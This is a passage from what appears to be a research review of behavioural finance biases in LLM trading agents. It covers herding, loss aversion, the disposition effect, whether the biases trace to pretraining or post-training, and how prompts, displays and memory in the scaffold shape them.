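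The agents' stock picks did not measurably improve their returns. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, the return left over after accounting for exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth stocks. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same sectors on the same days.

All five of Wang's models that traded actively were more likely to buy stocks with favorable news, but a stock's news score had almost no correlation (0.004) with its return over the next five days. Their buying looks more like the attention-driven buying of individual investors than the behavior in Garcia's simulation, where most agents avoided stocks that went viral. But favorable news about a company isn't the same as popularity.

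### Agents with customers' money

The largest record of live trading comes from Barton and colleagues, who work for the company that built the agents. In February and March 2026, customers put their own cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, each with an agent that traded 12 "memecoins", tokens whose value depends mainly on their popularity. After 21 days, the median account had lost about half its value, and 16 percent of accounts had made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3 percent in fees, which is a lot for anyone who trades often.

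The agents often acted together. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Every agent ran on the same Qwen model and chose from the same 12 tokens, so they could have made the same trades without copying each other.

The company's second group of agents, which traded mostly with simulated money from June 2026, also chased rising prices. They opened positions after a rise of more than 0.75 percent in an hour about two and a half times as often as they would have by trading at random times. Prices had risen by about 1.4 percent in the four hours before a typical purchase of this kind. On average, they did not rise further in the next four hours.

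Barton and colleagues also compared this group with 1,961 human traders on the same exchange. Over four days in August, 41 percent of the agents' completed trades made money, versus 50 percent of the humans'. But four days is a short period, and the human traders may have been better than average because they came from the exchange's leaderboard.

### Could anyone calculate the disposition effect?

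Odean's method requires the agent's full holdings at every sale, with purchase and current prices, and a partial record can mislead. Barton and colleagues report that 82 of a memecoin's 908 launch-day buyers still held it when the researchers checked, and that 89 percent of those 82 were losing money. If the price had fallen below what most buyers paid, nearly anyone still holding the token would have had a loss, so these figures alone don't show that the agents were reluctant to sell at a loss.

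Alpha Arena's prompts list the purchase price, current price and unrealized profit of every open position, which is what the calculation needs. The bitcoin trade shows why the results might still be limited. Just before the software sold at the target, Claude held bitcoin, ether and XRP, all at a profit. The sale counts as one realized gain and two paper gains, with no losses to compare them with. Since the coins move together, many other sales would have the same problem. A researcher would also have to separate the sales a model ordered from those its preset target or stop triggered.

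Several other records could support the calculation:

- Wang stored every reply and order from the 91 runs, and the prompts listed each holding's gain. In one related result, the agents were more likely to sell stocks that were far below their highest price of the past year. That is the opposite of holding on to losers, and of what Ouyang and Sui found in their simulated market, but a stock can be well below its high and still above its purchase price.
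- Barton and colleagues have each trade's price and frequent snapshots of the accounts, but they publish only summaries because the raw data identify customers.
- Naja and colleagues have published a log of 2,627 positions that their company's four agents closed between February and August 2026, mostly with simulated money. They report that the agents kept 97.5 percent of their total losses within preset limits and didn't take more risk after losing. But software enforced those limits, so the result doesn't show what the models would do with losing positions if they had to decide for themselves.

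### What brokers now offer

Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all introduced AI trading agents for ordinary customers in 2026. The products differ in how much customers delegate to the agent. SoFi's customers set trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices, while Public's customers approve each agent before it starts. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade.

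According to Finder's reading of their terms, all five firms leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer. The insurance that protects US brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, not losses from poor trades. If an agent sells winners too early or trades too often, the customer bears the cost.

These firms are probably in the best position to find out whether that happens. Brokers already keep records of orders, holdings and purchase prices, and Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. With many customers, a broker could also compare agents that had paid different prices for the same share, a comparison missing from Ouyang and Sui's study.

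### Advice to people is a different matter

Some of the most encouraging evidence on AI and investing concerns people who make their own trades with an AI's help. In November 2026, Baldinger reported that adopting an AI assistant raised people's investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points and reduced the return they lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points.

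Chatbots may also reinforce people's existing views. In an experiment with 374 people, *The Double-Edged Mind* found that those with access to a chatbot were more likely to invest in the stock market and stay invested, but also more inclined to look for confirmation of what they already believed.

Neither study tests delegated trading. A model might recommend an index fund when asked for advice and still build a concentrated portfolio when it allocates the money itself. In LiveTradeBench, GPT-4o consistently concentrated on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, three of the 15 stocks available.

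## Do the biases come from training?

Training shapes how language models handle risk, but nobody seems to have traced a bias in a trading agent to the text or training stage that caused it. In the best-controlled experiment, a model's mix of biases depended more on its pretraining than on the example answers developers later trained it on. Later training still matters. Models trained in mathematical reasoning choose more rationally, and a small amount of training in harmlessness and honesty made one model extremely cautious.

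### Three explanations

The most common explanation is inheritance, in which a model picks up people's mistakes from their writing during pretraining. A second possibility is that post-training adds the biases, perhaps through human ratings. Or post-training may remove biases, with practice in mathematics replacing habits picked up from forums. Each explanation could be right about some biases and wrong about others, but they predict different things:

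| Explanation | After pretraining only | Same pretrained model, different post-training | Different pretrained models, same post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Biased | Similar biases | Different biases |
| Added by post-training | Little bias | Different biases | Similar biases |
| Removed by post-training | Biased | Less bias after the right kind of training | Less bias in both |

Papers on AI and investing often assume that models inherit biases from their training data. Garcia attributed the agents' avoidance of viral stocks to skepticism learned from investment advice, and Payne attributed his models' attitudes to risk to the language of each field. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) write in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* that biases in training data are "likely to be replicated" in a model's decisions. None of them tested this by changing a model's pretraining data. A biased trade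 is consistent with all three explanations, so telling them apart requires changing the training while keeping the questions the same.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for one stage of post-training. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions with example answers. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, while T5's had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on each set separately, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations and producing 12 models. The seeds change details such as the order of the examples.

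They then scored every model on 32 biases. Thirty came from Malberg and colleagues' test, so the list includes loss aversion, framing and the tendency to sell winners. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far a biasing detail in the question moves the model's answer.

If the instruction data causes the biases, models trained on the same instructions should have similar scores. If pretraining causes them, models that share a pretrained model should. The researchers measured this with several statistics, including the silhouette score, which for each model is

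s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and 0 means the grouping is uninformative.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
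| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Pretraining mattered more than instruction data on every measure, but its score of 0.104 is low. Two models with different pretraining were only about 12 percent further apart than two that shared it, compared with 4 percent for instruction data. Most of the variation is therefore between models in the same group, and seeds and test noise contribute to it. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, which is too strong, because both effects were small even though pretraining's was larger.

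With the same model and data, some random seeds gave a bias score near zero and others gave a much higher one. Even after averaging over three seeds, the retrained models' scores had a correlation of only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the versions their developers had released. Attributing a single trained model's biases to its training data ignores the effect of the seed.

The simplest version of inheritance also doesn't easily explain how the models scored before instruction training. One of the 32 biases is a tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before instruction training, OLMo scored 0.04 on it and T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed much bias. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the new models kept the direction of bias that went with their pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues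 infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that instruction training brings out. Another possibility is that models without instruction training answer questions so badly that their scores come out near zero whatever tendencies they have.

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data, and any of these could explain why the models trained from them differ. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. Those two models are the same size and have similar designs, so architecture probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

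Even so, the experiment doesn't show that investors' writing causes the biases. Testing that would require pretraining the same model twice, with and without such text, which Itzhak and colleagues consider too expensive. Their main experiment also ended with training on example answers. It left out training on human ratings and reasoning training, the two stages that the other explanations depend on.

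### Cheerful and gloomy restaurant reviews

An easier way to test whether the content of the text matters is to give an already trained model more to read. *Memory and Generative AI* (Zheng, 2025) did this with GPT-4o-mini. It is an earlier version of the study that used irrelevant pictures, and it has the same choice between a bond and a stock.

Zheng had a model write thousands of fictional news stories and restaurant reviews, then trained four copies of GPT-4o-mini, each on either stories or reviews written in a single mood.

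| Extra training text | Documents | Chose the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Good financial news | 9,987 | 65% |
| Bad financial news | 2,713 | 49% |
| Good restaurant reviews | 3,991 | 49% |
| Bad restaurant reviews | 4,009 | 36% |

The restaurant result is more convincing because the two sets of reviews were almost the same size and had nothing to do with investing. The gap was 13 points in this version and 9 points in the May 2026 version. The copies trained on good news also took more risk than those trained on bad news in five other tests. When Zheng asked the two to sort real headlines into good and bad news for a company, the copy trained on good news gave an average score of 0.22 and the copy trained on bad news gave −0.38.

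Zheng attributes this to memory, meaning the associations stored in the model's weights, not the notes an agent's software saves between sessions. On this account, a prompt makes related text more likely. After thousands of reviews in which a night out goes well, a happy ending becomes more likely in any story, including one about buying a stock. A picture of a marriage proposal would likewise make cheerful associations more likely when the model makes its choice.

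This is good causal evidence that the text a model is trained on can change how much risk it takes, even when the text is about something else. It is weaker evidence that models inherit these biases from their training data. The extra training made the models more or less willing to buy the stock, which isn't one of the catalogued biases, and nothing in it made them hold on to losing investments or weigh losses more than gains. It also differed from pretraining, which mixes cheerful and gloomy text, because each copy was trained on thousands of documents in a single mood just before the test.

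In the paper's appendix, choices became "almost rational" when Zheng used a reasoning model or asked the models to work through the problem step by step. This seems to contradict Zheng's argument that memory-driven choice is a deep and lasting feature of language models that can't easily be fixed.

### What a prompt can show about training

Yechiam and Tarabeih studied where biases originate by prompting GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B with descriptions of what people do. They reported the models' responses in August 2026.

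In one experiment, researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that both have the same value. In one version, the prompt said that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which implies a preference for Tenits because the two are worth the same. The models then chose between a sure 10 units of one currency and a coin flip that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. In 37.5 percent of runs, the model took the sure option when it was in the popular currency but not when it was in the other one. When the sure option was half as large, so that following the crowd cost money, the figure fell to 17 percent.

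In another version, the prompt said that people prefer 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This is almost no evidence that people prefer Tenits themselves, since anybody would rather have 28 of something than 26 of its equivalent. The models favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o stated in every run that people prefer them. Yechiam and Tarabeih fairly call this faulty mimicry, though the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which encourages readers to infer a preference. Some humans would probably infer one too, but the researchers didn't test any.

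The experiments on loss aversion are closer to finance. The models read about a made-up study in which people either avoided losses or sought gains, then faced the same coin flips themselves. Qwen's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.74 after it read that people avoided losses and about 0.94 after it read that they sought gains. For GPT-4o, the values were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the study's size from 10,583 participants to 43 made almost no difference, although the smaller study deserved less trust.

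Finally, the models read abstracts of real research. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with nothing to read. It was 1.79 after GPT-4o read the abstract by Brown and colleagues, who found a mean of 1.96 in people, and 1.52 after it read their whole paper instead. With the abstract by Yechiam and Zeif, who found 1.07, it was 1.04. Qwen's λ varied much less, from 1.05 with the Yechiam and Zeif abstract to 1.17 with the Brown abstract.

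The prompt told the models to answer using *only* the text provided, so a model that had just read that people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains was arguably following instructions when it did the same. That can't be the full explanation, because Bini and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave 12 models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three questions about prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like ones rose by about 20.

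Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers on biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. This is well supported when the papers appear in a prompt. An agent whose data feed includes research on investor psychology might start to behave like the investors in it. But GPT-4o's loss-aversion estimate of 1.09 without an abstract counts against the idea that training has the same effect. Its training data almost certainly included a great deal about loss aversion, which economists have written about since 1979, usually with an estimate of about 2. If reading such reports in training were enough to make a model loss-averse, GPT-4o should have been loss-averse before it saw any abstract.

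A more basic limit is that a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only reveal how an already trained model tends to respond to a piece of text. The tendency to copy must have come from training somehow, but the experiment can't identify which stage or documents were responsible. It also can't show how a paper affects a model as one of millions of pretraining documents, where its effect could be much smaller than when it is the only document in the prompt.

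### Larger models and human-like preferences

Bini and colleagues compared three models from each of four developers: a large recent model, a smaller one and an older one, all released between 2022 and 2024. Each model answered 16 classic questions 100 times. Six questions were about preferences and ten about beliefs.

The large recent models answered the questions about beliefs most rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the six questions about preferences, though, the large recent models answered more like humans. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the typical human answer to four of them, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one.

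The table shows how often the four large models gave the typical human answer to each preference question.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when gains become losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Turns down a good bet that might lose | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Gives small chances too much weight | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judges each choice in isolation | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
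| Avoids bets with unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Is less patient about today than about later dates | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The four models agree on only two rows, and on one of those none of them gave the human answer. A general statement that preferences become more human-like therefore describes an average across models that often disagree. Newer models gave significantly more human-like answers than older ones, but the increase from small models to large ones was not statistically significant. The size comparison is also shaky because it treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, and GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4 on a general knowledge test.

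The good results on beliefs have limits too. The large models judged the persistence of a series correctly only when they forecast one step ahead. When they forecast five steps ahead, they overestimated it, as people do.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback (RLHF) pulls models toward human attitudes. This would explain the trend in preferences if newer and larger models rely on it more. They say that a full analysis is beyond the paper. They can't test the idea with their data because, by their account, developers used human feedback on all 12 models, leaving none without it for comparison. The newer models also had more training data and different architectures.

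Memorization could explain both trends just as well. The questions come from famous papers, and textbooks that discuss them usually work out the correct answer to questions about beliefs but mainly report what most people chose on questions about preferences. A model that remembers more of its training text would look more rational on beliefs and more human on preferences, even without feedback from human raters.

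The size effect may also come from distillation, the common practice of training a small model to imitate a large one. Gemini 1.5 Flash was made this way. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that advanced models reproduced the human link between personality and risk-taking, but their distilled versions did not. Small models may therefore look less human because of how developers trained them, whatever their size.

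### Training in mathematics

Ge and colleagues have the best evidence that post-training can remove biases. Besides testing commercial models, they compared conversational versions of open models with versions trained for mathematical reasoning. Because the versions are otherwise closely related, differences between them are easier to attribute to training.

The researchers fitted a simplified version of prospect theory to each model's choices. One parameter, which can be called decisiveness, measures how reliably a model picks the option that its fitted preferences favor. A value near zero means the model chooses almost at random. They capped the parameter at 1,000.

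| Model | Gains, conversational | Gains, reasoning | Losses, conversational | Losses, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 | 726 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 | 1,000 | 121 | 1,000 |

Both conversational Qwen models chose almost at random when the options were losses, but their reasoning versions did not. The reasoning versions' choices closely followed expected value, so they were much less sensitive to whether options were worded as gains or losses. The benefit of reasoning was less consistent when the models saw past payoffs instead of stated odds. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5 fell to 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses, while the reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 stayed above 450 on both.

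Olmo's developers also publish the version of the model saved after each stage of post-training, so Ge and colleagues could look for the stage that caused the difference. The first stage trains the model on example answers. The second uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers and has a similar purpose to RLHF. The last rewards the model for correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics.

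When the odds were stated, the 7B reasoning model's decisiveness was already 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses after the first training stage. The conversational model's was 309 and 130 after its first stage, and 215 and 121 at the end of training. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the later stages and suspect that the example answers caused the difference between the two models. When the models saw past payoffs instead, their tables suggest that the preference stage did have an effect. Decisiveness rose at that stage in all three Olmo models they followed, and in the 7B reasoning model it rose from 22 to 1,000 for gains.

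None of this looks like preference training pulling a model toward human attitudes, so it counts against Bini and colleagues' conjecture but doesn't refute it. People don't necessarily choose the "better" answers used in DPO, and this evidence comes from choices in three basic pairs of gambles, not the 16 classic questions.

Olmo's history also suggests that post-training can make a model's choices less rational. Its developers built the 7B conversational model from the reasoning model as it stood after its first stage. That earlier version was almost perfectly decisive when given stated odds, and further training on conversational answers made it less so. A company that adapts a reasoning model to chat pleasantly with customers could have the same problem.

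These comparisons don't show whether the training changed the model's preferences or only taught it to calculate before choosing. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the two versions differ in how they reach a choice as well as in their weights. Switching reasoning on in a single model can change its behavior a great deal, sometimes for the worse, as Qwen3-14B's bubbles in the forecasting market showed. Training in mathematics seems to help most when the prompt includes a calculation to do.

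### Training to be harmless

Developers also train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and this seems to make them cautious. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on a version of Mistral 7B that had received little such training. They trained it on only about 60 pairs of good and bad answers for each quality. In one pair, a user asks how to build a bomb, and the good answer is a refusal.

When asked whether it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor, the original model mostly said risk-neutral. After training on all three qualities, it said risk-averse 98 percent of the time. It also put less money into risky bets and moved from an S&P 500 fund toward Treasury notes. Telling it to love risk did not easily reverse the change. The change did not require training examples that mentioned investing. Similarly, restaurant reviews were enough to change GPT-4o-mini's choices.

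Whether the caution is a mistake depends on the task. In the researchers' main test, a model has $10 and decides how much to bet, with even odds of doubling the stake or losing it. Refusing the bet is rational because it gains nothing on average. A risk-averse investor should stake nothing, and a risk-neutral one would be indifferent to the amount. Avoiding the S&P 500 is more likely to cost a customer money, since shares have returned more than Treasury notes over the long run, but it could still be right for someone who needs the money next year.

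The training also seems to have damaged the model. Ouyang and colleagues had each version read transcripts of company earnings calls and score whether the firm would invest more. The original averaged 0.124, and a version trained only on harmlessness averaged 0.050. The version trained on all three qualities averaged 0.001, and its scores no longer predicted investment. An average so close to zero suggests that it had learned to give noncommittal answers to almost anything. The versions trained on a single quality predicted investment better than the original, so a little of this training may have helped.

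*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a later version of the work, extended the study to 50 models. A ten percent higher ethics score was associated with a two to eight percent lower risk appetite. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Mistral. But the result concerns risk aversion, which is compatible with expected utility, and it doesn't show that safety training makes a model weigh losses more than gains or hold on to losing shares.

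Preference training can also target these errors directly. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used DPO to make models follow the risk preferences of an assigned persona, and found that it can make their handling of losses more rational. The same kind of training can thus push a model toward or away from a bias, depending on which answers it rewards. It is still unknown whether ordinary human feedback rewards human-like attitudes to money. Someone could test this fairly easily by putting Bini and colleagues' 16 questions to an open model before and after training it on people's ratings.

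## Does the set-up around the model create or remove the biases?

The set-up can create biased trading much more easily than it can remove it. A prompt describing a loss-averse investor makes models weigh losses more heavily, while a prompt asking for rational choices reduces bias only a little. Changing what the software shows the model often reduces bias more than telling it how to think. The disposition effect should depend on the set-up more than any other bias does, because it can appear only if the agent has access to its purchase prices, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

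### Telling the model what kind of investor to be

The persona prompt is the easiest part of the scaffold to change. Yee and Koh ran the same tasks on four models under six personas. The table shows each model's score under the rational persona, followed by its highest score under any biased persona.

| Model | λ | Herding rate | Extrapolation (θ) | Disposition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.12 → 3.00 | 58% → 90% | 0.44 → 0.88 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
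| GPT-4o | 1.18 → 2.85 | 56% → 82% | 0.54 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 → 2.60 | 78% → 88% | 0.43 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.46 → 2.10 | 54% → 71% | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.00 → 0.12 |

Average herding across the four models rose from 61 to about 83 percent. Yee and Koh report a rise from 61 to 90 percent in their summary, but the 90 percent is for GPT-4o-mini alone.

The loss-averse persona describes someone who finds losses particularly painful, which is almost the definition of loss aversion, so a high λ partly shows that the models followed the persona. But the persona didn't specify how much more painful losses should be than gains, and λ was close to or above the classic human estimate of 2.25 for all four models.

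The disposition score changed least, but none of the six personas describes an investor who likes to lock in gains or waits to break even. Any disposition effect had to come indirectly from a persona written for another bias, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that models lack emotional attachment to their holdings.

### Telling it to be rational

Unlike Yee and Koh, Bini and colleagues could measure the difference between a rational persona and no persona. They added one sentence to the prompt, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over their 12 models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief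 questions. These changes are small, given that the large models often gave the typical human answer to a preference question more than half the time.

Bini and colleagues argue that the rational persona works partly by making models more analytical. Each model labeled its own answers as intuitive or analytical, and the persona raised the analytical share by 11.4 percentage points. Analytical answers were about 40 points more likely to be rational, so this shift could account for about 4.6 points (0.114 × 40), roughly the whole gain in rational answers. But the answer template put the label after the choice, and models write their answers in order, so the label can't have influenced the choice and may only describe it.

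Adding more detail to the prompt didn't help. On three questions about prospect theory, a four-step guide to calculating expected utility did no better than the single sentence. The template may explain this result too, because unless the researchers changed it for this test, the models had to choose before working through any of the steps. In a forecasting task, telling large models exactly what kind of random process had produced the data made their forecasts more biased, although the same information makes no difference to people's forecasts.

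Changing the information can do more than asking for better thinking, as Zhang and colleagues found when they put both probabilities in the prompt.

### Inflating and deflating a bubble

Ouyang and Sui changed the prompts of every agent in their simulated markets. For each of 20 patterns of thinking, they wrote one prompt encouraging it and one discouraging it. The asset was worth 14, and with the ordinary prompt the result was 16.96. The table shows eight of the 20 patterns. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from 16.96.

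| What the prompt targeted | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that "this time is different" | 22.53* | 14.91* |
| Following price trends instead of news | 22.28* | 15.44* |
| Buying in order to resell for more | 22.02* | 15.44* |
| Extrapolation | 20.15 | 14.73* |
| Overconfidence | 17.88 | 16.14 |
| Herding | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09* | 16.80 |

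These numbers are almost certainly average prices. Ouyang and Sui describe the differences as changes in the strength of each pattern, but their scores for those patterns only run from 0 to 1.

On that reading, encouraging the agent to believe that this time is different nearly tripled the bubble, from about 3 above the asset's value to 8.5. Discouraging extrapolation removed about three-quarters of it. The ordinary prompt already called the agent rational and stated the asset's value of 14, but a bubble still formed.

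The discouraging prompts may have worked without removing a bias. The one aimed at trend-following also told agents to give priority to the constant fundamental value, so it may have helped by reminding them that this value was 14. Testing a prompt that repeated the value without mentioning any bias would distinguish between the two explanations.

Encouraging one bias, loss aversion, produced the most accurate price. Agents told to be loss-averse priced the asset at 14.09, presumably because someone who fears losses won't pay 20 for a share that the experimenters will buy back at 14. The prompts about the disposition effect made no significant difference to the price, though encouraging it may have lowered the price a little. That would make sense, since an agent that sells its winners will sell when the price rises.

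Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails" in the prompts of trading agents. Their experiment shows that such prompts can move a price when every agent has the same prompt. It doesn't show what would happen if some customers told their agents to ride a bubble.

### Telling agents to follow the crowd

A persona that changes a model's answer to a one-off question may have little effect over a year of trading. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* describes a test in which 32 agents traded five US stocks at 2024 prices. Each agent picked its trades using either company accounts or price patterns, and could switch methods every ten trading days. Before each decision, the software showed the agent how many agents used each method and how much the other method would have earned.

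Half the agents had a persona that was strongly loss-averse, and half had one that wasn't. The researchers varied three other traits in the same way: herding, comparing one's wealth with what the other method would have earned, and sensitivity to mispricing. They tested four models to see whether agents with a strong trait switched methods as behavioral finance predicts.

The loss-aversion persona had a clear effect in all four. This isn't surprising, because it included an instruction to postpone major switches after losses, and the researchers' score measured how much agents stayed put after their returns fell. The contrasting persona included an instruction to cut losers decisively, so the test compared two opposite instructions and had no agents without either one.

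The herding persona had a significant effect only in Qwen-2.5-72B, and even that may be luck. The researchers ran 12 tests, not counting loss aversion, and two were significant, each with a p-value of 0.04. If none of the personas had any effect and the tests were independent, two or more would come out significant about 12 percent of the time.

GPT-4o-mini herded 90 percent of the time under Yee and Koh's herding persona, but showed no clear herding in the trading task. In that task, the model was also told to maximize profit and shown how each method had performed, which may have outweighed the persona. A customer who types a personality into a trading app can't assume the agent will still follow it months later.

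Other instructions in the same study could accidentally create a bias. The agents' trading prompt included the instruction to "prefer BUY/SELL and minimize HOLD", which would be an obvious cause if they traded too much.

### What the software shows the model

The best causal evidence on any part of the scaffold concerns a list of assets that the software highlighted for agents. The second group of agents that Barton and colleagues studied could trade about 100 assets, but the list showed only nine: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. Agents opened 46.5 percent of their positions in assets on the list, compared with 8.9 percent if they had chosen at random.

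Assets on such a list may deserve the attention they get, so Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which appeared on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which was in much the same market position but did not appear. Agents opened 290 positions in third-placed assets and 160 in fourth-placed ones. The researchers estimate that being listed made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be picked. Some of these agents' tendency to buy after price rises may therefore come from a display that always includes the biggest recent gainers.

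Settings also had a large effect. Customers set their agent's risk tolerance on a five-point slider, and each step added about 0.4 to its leverage (the size of its bets relative to the money behind them). The typical agent used leverage of five in both calm and volatile markets. Much of this pattern came from how the customer had set the slider, so the trades alone are weak evidence that the model ignores risk.

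Seeing company names can be enough to make a model trade. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a test in which the model Step-3.5-Flash had no market data or research tools. It placed orders when it could see real companies' names and kept everything in cash when the researchers hid them. The names presumably led the model to use what it had learned about those companies in training.

Removing information can also make an agent's temperament appear to change. *LiveOption* (2026) had three models trade options and removed one input at a time. Without the "Greeks" (measures of how an option's price responds to things like the share price and the passage of time) and without price data over several time spans, completed trades fell from 29.5 to 4.4 a session. The agents looked far more cautious, though their models hadn't changed. Ge and colleagues tested another scaffold decision, whether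 to give a model stated odds or past payoffs.

### What the agent remembers

A purchase price can bias an agent only if the agent has access to it, so researchers who ask one-off questions have to include the price in the prompt.

Ouyang and Sui's agents had to keep track of their own purchase prices. The sample prompt lists market prices for the last three rounds and the agent's own trades for the last one. If an agent buys at 17 in round 5, the purchase appears only in the round 6 prompt, and by round 9 even the market price from round 5 is gone. Each round's notes replace the previous ones, so the agent has to copy the purchase price forward every round. If it had a 90 percent chance of doing so each time, the price would still be in its notes after ten rounds only 35 percent of the time.

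The agents' notes did predict their trades. An agent whose plan leaned toward buying was about 40 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next round than one whose plan leaned toward selling. The notes may guide the trades, or the same view of the market may produce both. Swapping two agents' notes between rounds would show which explanation is right.

Trading software can record a purchase price without including it in the model's prompt. In the study of trading methods, the software recorded each stock's purchase price, and the loss-averse persona included an instruction to give extra weight to the agent's "cost basis". But the published trading prompt lists the current position and the latest day's return, but not the purchase price. Unless the software supplied the price some other way, the agents couldn't follow that instruction.

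Two 2026 experiments changed what agents remember while keeping everything else the same, but neither measured a bias. In an artificial market, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compared a strategy that used memory with one that didn't. Returns were 42.7 percent with memory and 42.3 percent without, a gap the paper describes as intentionally small.

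The effect was much larger in *LiveOption*. When agents lost access to the state of their own portfolio, their maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) rose for all three models, from an average of 4.4 percent to 12.4 percent. A company therefore shouldn't try to prevent a disposition effect by hiding the whole portfolio record. It could hide only the purchase price, which an agent rarely needs except to work out tax.

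### Forecast first, then trade

In each round, Ouyang and Sui's agents wrote an analysis, then price forecasts, then orders, then notes. The researchers think this sequence helps explain why the agents' trades followed their forecasts more closely than people's do. A model generates each word based on the words before it, so a forecast of rising prices makes a buy order more likely to follow.

The link between the agents' forecasts and their trades is real but not especially strong. If returns are in decimals, as the size of the estimates suggests, an agent that forecast a 10 percentage point higher return for the round was 5 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. For forecasts ten rounds ahead, the same difference added only about 2 points. The agents also had to consider an order every round and traded for free, whereas people have to remember to log in and often face trading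 costs. That alone could make the agents' trades follow their forecasts more closely than people's do. Since all the agents forecast before trading, the data can't show whether forecasting first mattered.

Other evidence suggests that stating a belief doesn't reliably control the choice, as in Zheng's experiment with a bond and a stock.

Barton and colleagues found something similar with risk. They told agents to calculate, before opening a position, how far the price could move before the exchange would liquidate it (close it by force because losses had used up the money behind it). Agents did so 45 percent of the time, and their bets were no smaller when they did. Positions opened after the calculation were liquidated 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, since agents may have been more likely to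 do it when planning an aggressive trade. But it didn't restrain them, and Barton and colleagues conclude that limits on risk have to be built into the software that places the order.

Asking for a forecast first could be harmful where trades do follow forecasts, because an agent that extrapolates too much would then trade on that mistake more consistently.

### One agent or a team

Some scaffolds divide the work among several agents. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four such designs, which they call frameworks, on the same five models. From August 1 to September 30, 2025, the agents made one decision a day on each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The table shows the range of the five models' returns on the stocks.

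| Framework | How it works | Tesla | BioMarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | One agent with a memory of past decisions | +10.6% to +40.8% | −13.9% to +3.8% |
| TradeAgent | Analysts debate, a trader decides, managers check | −38.7% to +21.9% | −9.5% to +14.6% |
| HedgeFundAgent | Sixteen specialists report to two managers | −29.2% for all five | +23.7% for all five |
| DeepFundAgent | Signals combined with a memory of past portfolios | −15.4% to +13.9% | −1.1% to +5.5% |

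Qian and colleagues conclude that the framework matters more than the model. The average returns on Tesla are consistent with this, ranging from −29 to +25 percent across frameworks and from −10 to +3 percent across models.

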